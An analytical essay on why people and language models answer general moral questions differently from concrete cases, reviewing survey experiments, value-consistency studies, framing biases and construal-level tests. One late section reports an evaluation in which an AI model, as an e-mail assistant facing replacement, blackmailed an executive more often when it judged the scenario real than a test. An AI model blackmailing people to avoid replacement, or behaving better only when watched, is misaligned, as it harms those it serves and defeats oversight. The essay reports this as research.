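| Case and the answer counted | General question | Case without names | Case with names |
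|---|---|---|---|
| School certificate: overturn the refusal | 39% | 39% | 49% |
| Police job: overturn the rejection | 28% | 29% | 39% |
| Medicine: overturn the refusal to pay | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Human dignity: support the restriction | 20% | 61% | 53% |
| Average of all four | 37% | 45% | 48% |
| Average without the dignity case | 42% | 39% | 46% |

The dignity case accounts for almost three quarters of the rise between the general questions and the cases with names. Without it, participants were slightly less likely to intervene in a case without names than in general, and only 4 points more likely in a case with names. The interval around each concrete case's share is about 25 points wide, so a 10-point difference in one case could easily be chance.

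This conflicts with the summary by Almeida and Struchiner, who write that wording affected the Polish participants in cases about rules as well as in the case about dignity. The three rule cases gave little support for that claim in Poland, even if they did in Brazil.

The researchers' coding of the dignity case is also unclear. They say they counted the answer "no". For Grzegorz, "no" means that the court should leave the ban in place, but for the general question it means that the authorities should not restrict people's choices. It seems unlikely that only 20% thought the authorities should not do so, so the figure is probably the share who answered "yes", as in the table. If it is the share who answered "no", 80% supported restrictions in general, and the rise in the average across the four cases disappears.

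Even on the more likely reading, the two questions are very different. The general question does not mention customers throwing a person for fun. Someone might oppose restrictions while thinking of smoking or an embarrassing television show, then support the ban after learning what happens in the bar.

### Feelings about a particular person

The most popular explanation of the abstract/concrete paradox is emotion. People may feel anger at Bill or sympathy for Maria, but little about "a person" or "applicants". Struchiner and colleagues found the largest effect of wording among people who scored high on empathy.

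The intermediate versions in Brazil give this explanation some support. Almeida and Struchiner report that people with little emotional empathy answered these versions much as others answered the general questions, while highly empathic people answered them much as others answered the concrete versions. Reading about an unnamed pupil may have been enough to move empathic people, while less empathic people may have needed more detail.

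The Polish results fit less well with the idea that sympathy for a particular person causes the difference between rule and case. If it did, the difference should have been larger among more empathic people, as it was in Brazil. More empathic Polish participants were somewhat more likely to favour intervention whatever the wording, but the effect of wording did not reliably depend on empathy.

The medicine case is also hard to explain by sympathy. Its concrete version described Łucja, a 57-year-old woman with Parkinson's disease who could not afford the drug she needed. She seems at least as likely to arouse sympathy as a pupil or a job applicant, yet participants supported payment less often for her (51%) than in general (60%). Sympathy for Grzegorz doesn't clearly favour the ban either, since he wants the court to lift it.

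### Different answers without a contradiction

The difference may also come from the wording of the medicine questions. The general question was about drugs that "are necessary to cure specific individuals". In the concrete versions, the patient needed an expensive drug, but participants were not told that it would cure her. The general question therefore gave a stronger reason to pay, so participants could consistently support payment in general but not for Łucja.

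A general question also leaves the reader to imagine the typical case. Suppose someone is asked whether courts should overturn refusals of university admission for applicants who have passed an exam but have no school certificate. She pictures 100 such applicants and thinks 90 are not ready for university, so she says no. She then reads about a pupil with excellent results and decides this pupil is one of the ten who deserve an exception. Her answers differ, but she applied the same standard both times and need not have been moved by sympathy.

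People may also support a rule for good reasons that apply less strongly to each case under it. For example, a list of state-funded medicines helps the state control spending and treat patients alike. One exception would add little to spending, but the list would be pointless if courts overturned every refusal. Similar reasoning may explain why Caviola's participants were more resistant to a general rule of rescuing doctors first than to a single decision to do so. A judge is less free than a private person to make an exception on these grounds, because other patients may cite it in court.

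Matricardi (2025), in *Verdadeiras exceções* ("True exceptions"), objects that research on the paradox uses one name for several kinds of difference. In his example, a mother tells her son that he must stay at home at weekends if he gets a bad mark. He gets one, but looks so sad that she lets him go out. She has violated her own rule, and may feel that she can't justify it. If instead the house next door catches fire, she orders him out. This is a genuine exception, which she had not thought of when she made the rule but can easily justify.

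Matricardi also describes implicit exceptions, which people have in mind from the start. Someone who says lying is wrong usually knows that it is sometimes right to lie, and leaves this out to keep the statement short. The conflict is only between her statement and the fuller rule she follows.

The experiments do not separate these possibilities, because participants could answer only yes or no. Matricardi therefore doubts that similar results in Brazil and Poland show the same thing. The percentages would look alike even if Brazilian judges were breaking rules they accept and Polish judges were recognising exceptions to them. He also argues that measuring empathy cannot show which is happening, because the mother's concern for her son helps explain both why she lets him out when he is sad and why she orders him out when there is a fire.

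### When people see both versions

Showing people the rule and the case together can help test whether they regard the difference as a mistake. They may correct one of their answers if they were simply swayed by sympathy, but they should keep both if they see the case as a justified exception.

Almeida and Struchiner report that Brazilian law students and judges who saw more than one version tended to give the same answer to each. Most decided the concrete case as they had decided the general one, though some did the reverse. Seeing more than one version had less of this effect on lay people. Almeida and Struchiner conclude that judges do not endorse the difference between general and concrete answers, and recommend that judges imagine each case at several levels of detail before deciding it.

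The original paper's abstract is more cautious. Struchiner and colleagues found "no single pattern" across lay and expert participants, or across their exploratory and confirmatory studies. This summary deserves more weight because it covers everyone they tested. Consistent answers are also hard to interpret, because people who see two similar questions together may want to appear consistent, and lawyers have professional reasons to treat like cases alike even if they still think one case is special.

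Almeida and Struchiner think the effect could matter in Brazil's Supreme Federal Court, which can review a law in two ways. In a direct action, the judges consider whether the law is constitutional apart from any particular dispute. In an extraordinary appeal, they also receive the history of the case. Whether the law survives could then depend on which procedure its opponents chose. This concern is reasonable, but the experiments used texts about a paragraph long, and Almeida and Struchiner do not show that the two procedures produce different rulings. They point out that comparing past rulings would not settle the question, because real cases differ in many other ways.

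Consistency also does not show which answer is right. Almeida and Struchiner note that someone who believes there is a correct answer but doubts anyone can identify it might prefer to keep both procedures, so that at least some cases are decided correctly.

### Whether construal level theory explains the difference

Almeida and Struchiner, like Bystranowski and colleagues, explain their results mainly by empathy and do not use construal level theory. Matricardi says that the original Brazilian paper also mentions cognitive explanations, such as the idea that people use general knowledge for abstract cases and memory of particular episodes for concrete ones. He objects that these explain how people represent the two kinds of case, but not why people's answers to them conflict.

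The theory could still explain some of the results if the general questions made people think more abstractly than the detailed cases did. But the general questions also leave out most circumstances, such as Maria's exam results, and that alone could produce the difference. The why/how task avoids this problem because everyone judges the same story.

Comparing cases with and without names comes closer to a test of the theory, because both versions describe a particular person. In Poland, support for an exception was 10 points higher with names in two of the rule cases and 1 point higher in the third. In Brazil, the concrete versions differed reliably from the intermediate ones. These results are in the direction the theory predicts, but sympathy for an identified person would produce the same results. The versions with names also added other details that could affect the answers, describing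 the Polish police candidate as young and unemployed and Łucja as seriously ill.

A better experiment would put all the relevant facts into the general question as well. One group could decide whether courts should admit any pupil who has excellent exam results but has not yet finished school, and another could decide whether a court should admit Maria, who fits that description exactly. If the two groups still answered differently, missing facts could not explain it. The researchers would then need to measure how abstractly participants thought about the question and how much sympathy they felt, since either could cause the difference.

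## Language models asked for their values and given concrete cases

People also ask language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, both general and specific moral questions. A researcher may ask a model how important equality is, and a manager may ask it whom to lay off. If the general answer predicted the specific one, a short questionnaire would show how a model will act in situations nobody has tested. In most studies so far, general answers predict specific ones poorly. But most researchers also changed the answer format between the general question and the specific case, and format alone can change a model's answers a great deal.

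Nunes and colleagues (2024) described gaps between models' abstract principles and concrete judgments as "moral hypocrisy", according to *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026).

### A questionnaire and 3,000 requests for advice

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-40), whose 40 short descriptions of people cover Schwartz's ten broad values. The models rated how much each person was like them on a scale from 1 to 6.

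The researchers took the cases from 3,000 Reddit posts in which people ask for advice. Two models wrote an action to express each of the ten values, and the researchers arranged these actions into 15,000 four-option questions. In one post, a separated parent complains that their ex is about to introduce their three-year-old son to a new girlfriend without the discussion they had agreed on. The options are to insist on being consulted in future, propose a meeting about the agreement, focus on how much the boy will enjoy the bouncy castle, or remind the ex of family traditions.

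Huang and colleagues then compared each value's questionnaire score with how often the models chose the actions associated with it. The correlation averaged only 0.32 for the models, compared with 0.41 for 47 American participants.

The options may explain much of this gap. The ten models came from different companies and countries, yet their choices correlated at 0.99 or above, and the average human choices matched them almost as closely. Reminding an ex of family traditions is poor advice when the problem is a broken agreement, so even a respondent who values tradition might avoid it. Because the models chose so similarly, testing ten of them adds little evidence beyond testing one. If the ten values are treated as a sample, a single correlation of 0.32 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4 to 0.8.

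### Stated values and chosen actions

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, tested seven mostly older models on 56 values in 132 contexts, such as health in Nigeria. The models first rated how much they agreed with a value in a given context, then chose between two actions, one expressing the value and one rejecting it.

The two answers conflicted in only 14% to 19% of the 7,392 combinations. Shen and colleagues nevertheless describe large gaps, because they measured agreement with an F1 score that counts only rejections of a value:

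F1 = 2 × values rejected in both tasks / (values rejected in the rating + values rejected in the choice)

GPT-4o-mini scored highest, at 0.56, and GPT-3.5-turbo scored lowest, at 0.18. Shen and colleagues estimate that random answers would score about 0.3. But the models accepted most values, so a few conflicting answers lower the score a lot. Based on the published counts, both models would score about 0.9 if the formula counted acceptances instead.

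One of their examples shows how a gap can arise between the values a model states and the actions it chooses. When asked about work in India, a model disagreed with the value of social power, which involves control and dominance over others. But when given two actions, it chose the one that begins "I make decisions for my team, delegate tasks effectively" and goes on to mention enforcing timelines. Shen and colleagues count this as a contradiction that could threaten people's autonomy.

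However, most managers delegate tasks and set deadlines, including those who dislike dominating people. These actions sound competent when described, but the name of the value makes them sound bad. The abstract descriptions in the first Israeli study of taboo acts were similarly loaded.

Shen and colleagues did not collect open-ended answers, which might have given a different result. For example, a model asked how it would run the team might say that it would agree on deadlines with colleagues, assign tasks by skill, and make the decision itself only if the team could not. This answer mixes control with consultation, and a judge might reasonably score it low on social power. The contradiction would then disappear, even though the value and the situation are the same.

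Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, paired 23 general questions with specific cases. In one set, they asked whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, then whether an autonomous car should swerve into one person, or in another version two, to avoid hitting five pedestrians. They measured how much the share of answers that followed a principle changed from the general question to the cases. For moral questions, the average change was 24 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 42 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

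Some of these changes are not contradictions. A model can consistently consider a sacrifice acceptable without thinking the car must make it, and accepting one death to save five doesn't commit anyone to accepting two. In another test, the model was asked whether people care more about looks than money when choosing a partner, and then had to choose a partner while playing a character called Peter or Kate. Its two answers can differ without contradiction, because a character may not want what people in general want.

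### Newer models in value conflicts

In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They again used the PVQ-40 to measure general values. One of its items describes someone who thinks every person in the world should be treated equally.

For the concrete cases, the researchers chose 12 pairs of values that Schwartz's theory treats as opposed, such as security and self-direction, and wrote a public, a professional and a personal scenario for each pair. In one scenario, a government proposes total surveillance to prevent terrorism. GPT-4o turned the scenarios into full questions and later scored, from 1 to 6, how strongly each open-ended answer expressed a value. They adjusted for each model's average score, so the results show changes in the values'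 relative priority.

| Value | Change from questionnaire to cases | Models that changed in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition | +0.78 | 10 of 10 |
| Self-direction | +0.65 | 8 of 10 |
| Benevolence (welfare of people close by) | +0.64 | 10 of 10 |
| Power | −0.38 | 9 of 10 |
| Universalism (welfare of everyone and of nature) | −0.53 | 8 of 10 |
| Conformity | −0.99 | 9 of 10 |

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues interpret this as a shift from broad ideals to pragmatic priorities. The results for benevolence and universalism fit that description, but tradition is not obviously more pragmatic than conformity. The cases also set benevolence and universalism only against power or achievement, never against each other, so the results do not show that a model would favour a neighbour over a stranger.

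The changes are consistent enough in direction that most are unlikely to be random. However, the researchers compared reactions to single statements with open-ended answers to conflicts, so they cannot attribute the changes to concreteness alone. According to *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026), Liu and colleagues reported in *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* (2025) that models moved from "protective" to "personal" values when they no longer had to choose between two options. The same effect could partly explain the rise in self-direction.

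### How the answer format changes the result

Mahajan and colleagues kept the values and dilemmas the same and changed only the answers that 24 models could give. The models compared 16 values in pairs, such as truthfulness and privacy, then chose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas. The researchers used each set of answers to rank the values, then correlated the two rankings.

When models had to choose in both tasks, the correlation varied widely between models and was about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B. Llama's correlation rose to about 0.7 when models could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" to the general questions. When they could give these answers in both tasks, many models' correlations fell to around zero or below.

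Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings. They argue that this removes weak preferences from the general ranking and leaves the ones that matter in practice. That is plausible, but it can leave very little data. Sixteen values form 120 pairs, and the models gave neutral answers to between 48% and 100% of the general comparisons. A model that was neutral on 90% would leave about 12 comparisons, and connecting 16 values in one ranking takes at least 15. A correlation near zero can therefore mean that a model rarely chose one value over another, rather than that it contradicted its values.

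Smaller changes in how a question is presented can also affect models' answers. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), reversing the order of the options changed one model's verdict in 14.3% of highly ambiguous moral cases. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) reports that models' scores on a moral questionnaire can change when 1 means the highest rating instead of the lowest. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), both people and models expressed different values when given four options instead of two. In dilemmas where the model itself had to act, for example, both groups moved away from truthfulness and justice towards wisdom and cooperation.

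Some models respond to a value conflict without choosing a side. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 asked a clarifying question in 60% of its responses to value conflicts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro never did. A multiple-choice test would not show this difference, which may matter more to a user than which option the model picks.

Earlier studies disagreed about how serious the problem is. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found that models' answers to a political questionnaire changed when they did not have to pick an option, and changed again when the questions were open-ended. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) found models fairly consistent across paraphrases and between multiple-choice and open-ended questions. The choice of topics may partly explain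 the disagreement, since Moore and colleagues covered more than 300 and found less consistency on controversial ones such as euthanasia.

To separate the effect of format from the effect of a concrete case, researchers need to ask both the general question and the specific one in both formats. Suppose a model favours truthfulness in these shares of its answers (the numbers are invented):

| | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
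|---|---|---|
| General question | 80% | 60% |
| Specific case | 65% | 45% |

General multiple-choice answers and open-ended answers about specific cases differ by 35 points, of which 15 come from moving to a specific case and 20 from the change in format. None of the studies above reports this full comparison, although several control for other influences.

| Study | General answer | Specific answer | Controls |
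|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Rating | Choice of four actions | Five prompt wordings; questionnaire items in random order |
| Shen and colleagues | Rating | Choice of two actions | Eight prompt wordings; action order varied |
| Gu and colleagues | Yes or no | Choice of two actions | Ten paraphrases of each general question |
| Zhang, Xiao and colleagues | Reaction to a statement | Open-ended | Same scoring model and scale; five versions of each case |
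| Mahajan and colleagues | Choice of two values | Choice of two actions | Same answer options in two of the three comparisons |

The forced choices in *Mind the Gap* come closest to holding the format constant. The general ranking still predicted choices in the dilemmas much better for some models than for others, so format probably does not explain the whole gap between ranking and choices.

### Predicting where a model will misbehave

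In the studies so far, models choose or describe an action without carrying it out. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) instead tested whether what models say about themselves predicts their measured behaviour. It used nine evaluations and 12 model set-ups, including versions of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. One evaluation measured how often a model abandons a correct answer in each exam subject when a user disagrees. The researchers asked each model to predict its own rates, then correlated the predictions with the measured rates.

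| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's direct description of itself | 0.04 |
| A question framed as a conflict between its stated values | 0.09 |
| The model's prediction after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same, but about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

The models' stated values were therefore almost useless for predicting which situations would cause trouble. Even when the models could see the test questions, their answers about themselves predicted their behaviour no better than their answers about AI agents in general. They also said harmful behaviour was about 15 percentage points less common in themselves than in AI agents generally. The larger, newer models were not detectably better at describing themselves.

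These correlations are across situations within the same model, so they do not show whether a model whose stated values include honesty lies less than one whose stated values don't. Someone choosing between two models would want to know that.

### Written principles and specific conflicts

AI companies also write down the values they want their models to follow, in documents called model specifications or constitutions. Other models often use these texts to judge answers during training, so different readers have to reach similar verdicts from the same principle.

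Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated over 300,000 requests that each force a trade-off between two values. In one, a user asks for a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve the company's IT costs. Twelve models answered the requests and disagreed substantially on more than 70,000 of them.

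Three judges (Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) then checked whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's published specification. By majority vote, the judges found all five models noncompliant on 1.1% of 1,000 random requests and 5.1% of requests that divided the OpenAI models. Sometimes the specification seemed to rule out every answer. For example, if a request could serve either research or harm, answering it could violate a safety principle, while refusing could violate the instruction to assume the user has good intentions.

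In another 17.9% of the requests that divided the models, all five answers passed, even though at least two differed greatly in how strongly they favoured one of the values. The text therefore allowed quite different answers to the same request.

The judges also disagreed about what the text required. Two judges gave the same verdict about 72% of the time on average. Given how often each judge found a problem, they would have agreed about 52% of the time by chance. The usual measure of agreement beyond chance is kappa:

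kappa = (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. In one disputed case, a parent wanted a home-school science course that left out evolution and climate change, and the model wrote one. The o3 judge found no false statements in the course and approved it. Claude Sonnet 4 ruled that omitting two well-established theories violated the requirement of factual accuracy. Both judges applied the principle of accuracy but disagreed about whether an omission can violate it.

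The researchers designed these requests to be difficult, so the percentages do not show how often such problems arise in ordinary conversations. When all five models fail, the cause may be the models rather than the text. The judges' disagreements are harder to attribute to the models that answered, because the judges were reading the same answers.

Ranking the principles is unlikely to be enough to solve the problem. When Mahajan and colleagues added each model's own ranking of the 16 values to its instructions, the models' choices did not reliably move closer to their rankings, and Claude models' choices moved further away. A ranking also would not have settled the home-schooling case, because the judges disagreed about what accuracy requires.

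Worked examples could help more. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that judges who reason from very general principles can justify almost any result. His example is Justice Holmes, who appealed to the public welfare to uphold involuntary sterilisation. Sunstein would give priority to firm convictions about particular cases and reason from them by analogy. A model specification could similarly include a worked answer to the home-schooling request. A model would still have to decide which new requests resemble it, but the example would give more guidance than the word "accuracy" does.

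### When the answers should differ

A difference between general and specific answers can also reflect good judgment. Someone who generally values privacy more than protection may still tell paramedics where an unconscious friend lives. The general answer was never meant to cover every case, just as people leave out exceptions when they state a moral rule.

People's priorities also vary with the situation. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) reports that people's questionnaire profiles only weakly matched their priorities in concrete situations. Averaged across cultures, conformity scored slightly higher than self-direction in matters of law and rights, but self-direction scored about three times as high in personal life choices. A model that applied one ranking to both areas would be more consistent than people but would probably give worse advice.

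Some developers want models to adapt in this way. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models states that clear rules make behaviour predictable, but that following them rigidly can lead to poor outcomes in unforeseen situations. A model trained on such a document should sometimes depart from its general answers.

A model can also answer consistently without judging well. The training method tested in *Consistency Is Not Validity* cut the share of verdicts that changed with the order of the options from 14.3% to 6.6%. Yet when the model was given each side's account of the same conflict, it still agreed with whoever was telling the story about 44% of the time, almost as often as before training. In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026), people were often divided over ten value conflicts, with majorities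 of 52% to 74%. Where leading models favoured the same side, they did so in 87% to 99% of their answers. Such uniformity makes a model easier to predict, but it may hide a real moral disagreement.

The counter-argument does not excuse every difference, because the order of the options is not a moral reason. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) points out that moral questions often have no agreed answer to measure errors against. Researchers can still test whether a model responds to the right features of a case. In the example of the unconscious friend, they could replace the paramedics with a curious employer, and separately swap the order of the options or rephrase the question. A model with good judgment should give the friend's address to the paramedics but not to the employer, whatever the order of the options or the wording of the question.

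## Language models told that a case is distant, hypothetical or real

A language model might also judge a case differently when only its date, place or likelihood changes. As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct test of the theory's moral prediction on models. Such a test would describe the same wrong as near or distant, with and without an excuse. A few researchers have given models construal level tasks unrelated to morality, or moral cases in which other things changed along with distance. Others have found that models' moral verdicts shift with wording that should make no difference, so a careless test could easily mistake an effect of wording for an effect of distance.

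### Construal level tasks

In *Large Language Models Show Human-Like Abstract Thinking Patterns*, Yoo and Lee (2024) adapted the why/how task for two sizes of LLaMA-2, an early model from Meta. The models wrote short essays on 136 topics from the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate study. Before each topic, the researchers instructed the model either to look for the ultimate reasons behind the task or to set out specific steps. A program scored how concrete each essay was.

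| Model | Instruction | p | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | Paragraph | .386 | 0.11 |
| 7 billion parameters | One sentence | .028 | 0.27 |
| 13 billion parameters | Paragraph | .015 | 0.30 |
| 13 billion parameters | One sentence | .183 | 0.16 |

The last column is calculated from the published test statistics. The essays were more abstract after the abstract instruction in all four comparisons. This suggests a small effect, but no single result stays significant after a correction for four tests.

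Even if LLaMA-2's essays had been much more abstract, this might have shown only that the model followed the instruction, which was about the essay it was writing. Gong and Medin's students, by contrast, did the task before judging unrelated stories.

Sam Kirshner of UNSW Business School gave GPT-4 choices like those on the Behavior Identification Form (BIF). According to the school's *How ChatGPT bias affects product recommendations*, the model consistently preferred the abstract descriptions, which Kirshner calls an "abstraction bias". But a chatbot trained to be pleasant might choose these descriptions just because they are more flattering.

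Kirshner also compared advice to buyers and sellers of two laptops, one powerful but heavy and the other light but slower. A seller, with thousands of customers in mind, is more distant from the laptop's use than a buyer, who will have to carry it. People tend to value power more as sellers than as buyers, but GPT-4 recommended a much higher price for the powerful laptop in both roles. If a model already favours abstract features in every case, greater distance may have little effect on its judgments.

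### Moral cases at first and second hand

*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) comes closest to testing the effect of distance on moral judgment. In its story, a hospital doctor learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatments that never took place. The doctor either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. In the first-hand version, this happened recently in the respondent's own team, while in the second-hand version the respondent hears about it some time later.

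People who read the second-hand version rated the doctor as 0.34 points less motivated by duty on a six-point scale (interval 0.13 to 0.55). For the five models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the change was between −0.06 and +0.07. Wu and Dreher had decided in advance to treat any change within 0.20 points as practically no difference, and all five models met that standard.

The models therefore hardly responded to the change, but it is unclear whether people did. The first-hand readers came from a university mailing list and a magazine's website and were 34 years old on average, while the second-hand readers came from an online panel and were 49 on average. Wu and Dreher warn that these differences could explain the human result. The models' ratings also had limited room to rise, because 45% to 71% of their responses gave the highest possible rating on all three questions about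 duty.

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a cleaner manipulation of social distance, which replaces an anonymous stranger in existing dilemmas with someone close, such as "your family", while keeping the physical consequences the same. However, people owe their families things that they don't owe strangers. A model that breaks a rule for a brother but not for a stranger may therefore be applying a principle of loyalty, without representing one case more abstractly than the other.

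### What reruns of human experiments can show

Researchers have also rerun large sets of published experiments with language models as participants. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) reviews six such projects, none of them about construal level. One ran 70 preregistered American survey experiments on GPT-4. In another, more than 19,000 personas based on Claude 3.5 answered questions from 45 studies of media and communication.

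A larger study, cited by Wu and Dreher, reran 156 psychology and management experiments on language models. The models reproduced main effects more reliably than interactions and often made effects larger than they were in people. A main effect is a difference between two conditions, such as harsher ratings when a case is set next year. An interaction is a difference that depends on something else. The theory's moral prediction is an interaction, because distance should matter only when there is an excuse to discount, so models are less reliable stand-ins for people for testing it.

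Giving a model the Israeli stories about the flag, the siblings and the dog wouldn't help much either, because the stories and the articles about them are probably in its training data. The model could repeat a published result without having any general tendency to judge distant acts more harshly. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) found that models seldom reproduced findings that had failed to replicate in people. Models might therefore help researchers choose which human studies to repeat, but they may have learned from reports of the failures.

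### Moral verdicts that change with the wording

*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) is the best-known comparison of framing in people and models. In its first study, 285 Americans and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, answered 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems that set self-interest against the common good. The models were more altruistic than people in the self-interest problems. In the moral dilemmas, they showed a stronger bias towards doing nothing, known as omission bias.

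Further studies with 474 and 491 people found a second bias in most models, which leaned towards answering "no", so reversing the question could reverse their advice. In dilemmas based on Reddit posts, the researchers asked either whether someone was wrong to do something or whether they were wrong not to do it. According to 404 Media, people's answers differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points between "yes" and "no" wordings, compared with 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models.

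Both biases probably come from the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a comparison of three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version showed both biases, but the raw model and a version trained on data from psychology experiments did not.

Omission bias is hard to distinguish from a tendency to answer "no". Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tried to isolate the bias with 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, a friend can put down a badly injured deer. The first question is whether to have the friend do it, and the second is whether to stop him when he is about to do it. Answering "no" to both means accepting the deer's survival in the first case and its death in the second, just because neither outcome requires a decision to act.

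Among eight mostly older models, the share of such double refusals ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. But Gemini wasn't especially consistent, because it answered "yes" to both questions in another 23% of pairs. The researchers had selected scenarios likely to bring out the bias. Double refusals across all eight models averaged about 30% in those scenarios and 12% in a sample of the ones they had left out.

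But doing nothing always corresponds to "no" in these pairs, so a model that favours answering "no" would get the same score as one that avoids acting.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated several of these influences in ten newer models, using 20 dilemmas and 1.35 million answers. The study varied whether the question asked about approving or opposing, which option came first, and whether the options were "yes" and "no" or neutral labels such as A and B. On a scale where the maximum bias is 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a total bias of 0.91 towards "no", of which 0.70 came from the word itself and 0.21 from the order of the options.

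GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning looked almost unbiased, at 0.08, on the usual test of whether "yes" and "no" balance out. With neutral labels, it had a bias of 0.42 towards whichever answer affirmed the question. This was the model's largest bias, and the usual test alone would have missed it.

If a model is equally biased towards answering "no" for tomorrow and next year, the bias cancels out when researchers compare the two dates. The bias is a problem if it is so strong that the model answers "no" almost every time, because distance can then hardly change the answer, or if the wording that changes the date also changes the bias. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found models highly sensitive to changes as slight as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

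The effect of emotional wording can also be mistaken for an effect of distance, because researchers often describe near cases vividly and distant ones plainly. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that positive emotions raised models' ratings of everyday acts by up to 1.21 points on a seven-point scale, and negative emotions lowered them by up to 1.15. Vivid details like those in the near version of the lifeboat dilemma could shift ratings in this way even if distance had no effect.

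### When a model calls the case a test

Models sometimes say that a scenario looks invented. In its *Agentic Misalignment* study (2025), Anthropic had models act as an e-mail assistant at a fictional company. The assistant learns from the e-mails that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In one version, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real or an evaluation. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was a test.

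Construal level theory could explain this, but so could the sense of being watched. The theory treats unlikely events as distant, and an invented case is less likely than a real one, so the rule against blackmail should have more force in a test. But a test also implies that someone is watching and may grade the answer. That could change a model's behavior without making it think more abstractly, just as drivers slow down for a speed camera without thinking more abstractly about road safety.

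The comparison is also correlational, since the model itself judged whether the case was real. Reasoning that leads towards blackmail might also lead it to call the case real. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) later reported causal evidence that awareness of being evaluated reduces covert misbehaviour. That strengthens the explanation that models behave better because they think they are being observed, but it does not test whether a case being unreal has an effect of its own.

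Researchers could separate the two by telling the model both whether a case is real and whether anyone will review its answer:

| What the prompt states | If likelihood matters | If observation matters |
|---|---|---|
| Real case, nobody reviews the answer | Less weight on principle | Less strict |
| Real case, an auditor reviews the answer | Less weight on principle | Stricter |
| Invented case, nobody reviews the answer | More weight on principle | Less strict |
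| Invented case, an auditor reviews the answer | More weight on principle | Stricter |

The explanations lead to different predictions in two rows, the real case with an auditor and the invented case without one. However, the model may not treat a statement that nobody will read its answer as true, because such statements appear in tests.

It would be simpler to change the odds inside the story, as the 78-laboratory project did for people, and leave the model's own situation alone, so that every version looks equally like a test. For example, a manager might have to decide now what to do if an employee falsifies a safety record, with the chance of this given as 95% in one version and 5% in the other.

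### A sound experiment on distance

Such an experiment needs four versions of each story: near and far, each with and without an excuse. For example, a technician at a water company will sign for a safety check she hasn't done, either tomorrow or next year. Her excuse is that the testing machine has broken down and she checked the same pipe two days earlier. The versions without an excuse should replace these details with neutral ones of about the same length.

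All four versions matter because distance could change the verdicts in several ways. In the invented example below, the act scores −4 on principle, and the circumstances score −4 without the excuse and +2 with it. Principle and circumstances have equal weight when the act is near.

| What distance does | No excuse: near | No excuse: far | Excuse: near | Excuse: far | Softening by the excuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
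| Raises the weight of principle to 0.7 | −4.0 | −4.0 | −1.0 | −2.2 | 3.0 near, 1.8 far |
| Makes every verdict 0.6 points harsher | −4.0 | −4.6 | −1.0 | −1.6 | 3.0 near, 3.0 far |
| Weakens every reaction by a fifth | −4.0 | −3.2 | −1.0 | −0.8 | 3.0 near, 2.4 far |

The theory predicts that an excuse softens the verdict less at a distance, while the verdict without the excuse stays about the same. Testing only the stories with an excuse would not distinguish the top two rows, because the distant act looks worse in both. Measuring only how much the excuse softens the verdict would confuse the top row with the bottom one.

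The near and far versions should differ in as few words as possible. Setting the far version "next year" is safer than setting it "a century ago", which brings in other customs, or in a foreign country, which may bring in stereotypes. Unlike a human participant, a model has no home town and often no reliable information about today's date, so the prompt has to supply a viewpoint, for example by giving the date and asking for advice to a manager in a named city. Any effect would then concern how the model handles text about near and far events, which still matters to anyone who takes its advice.

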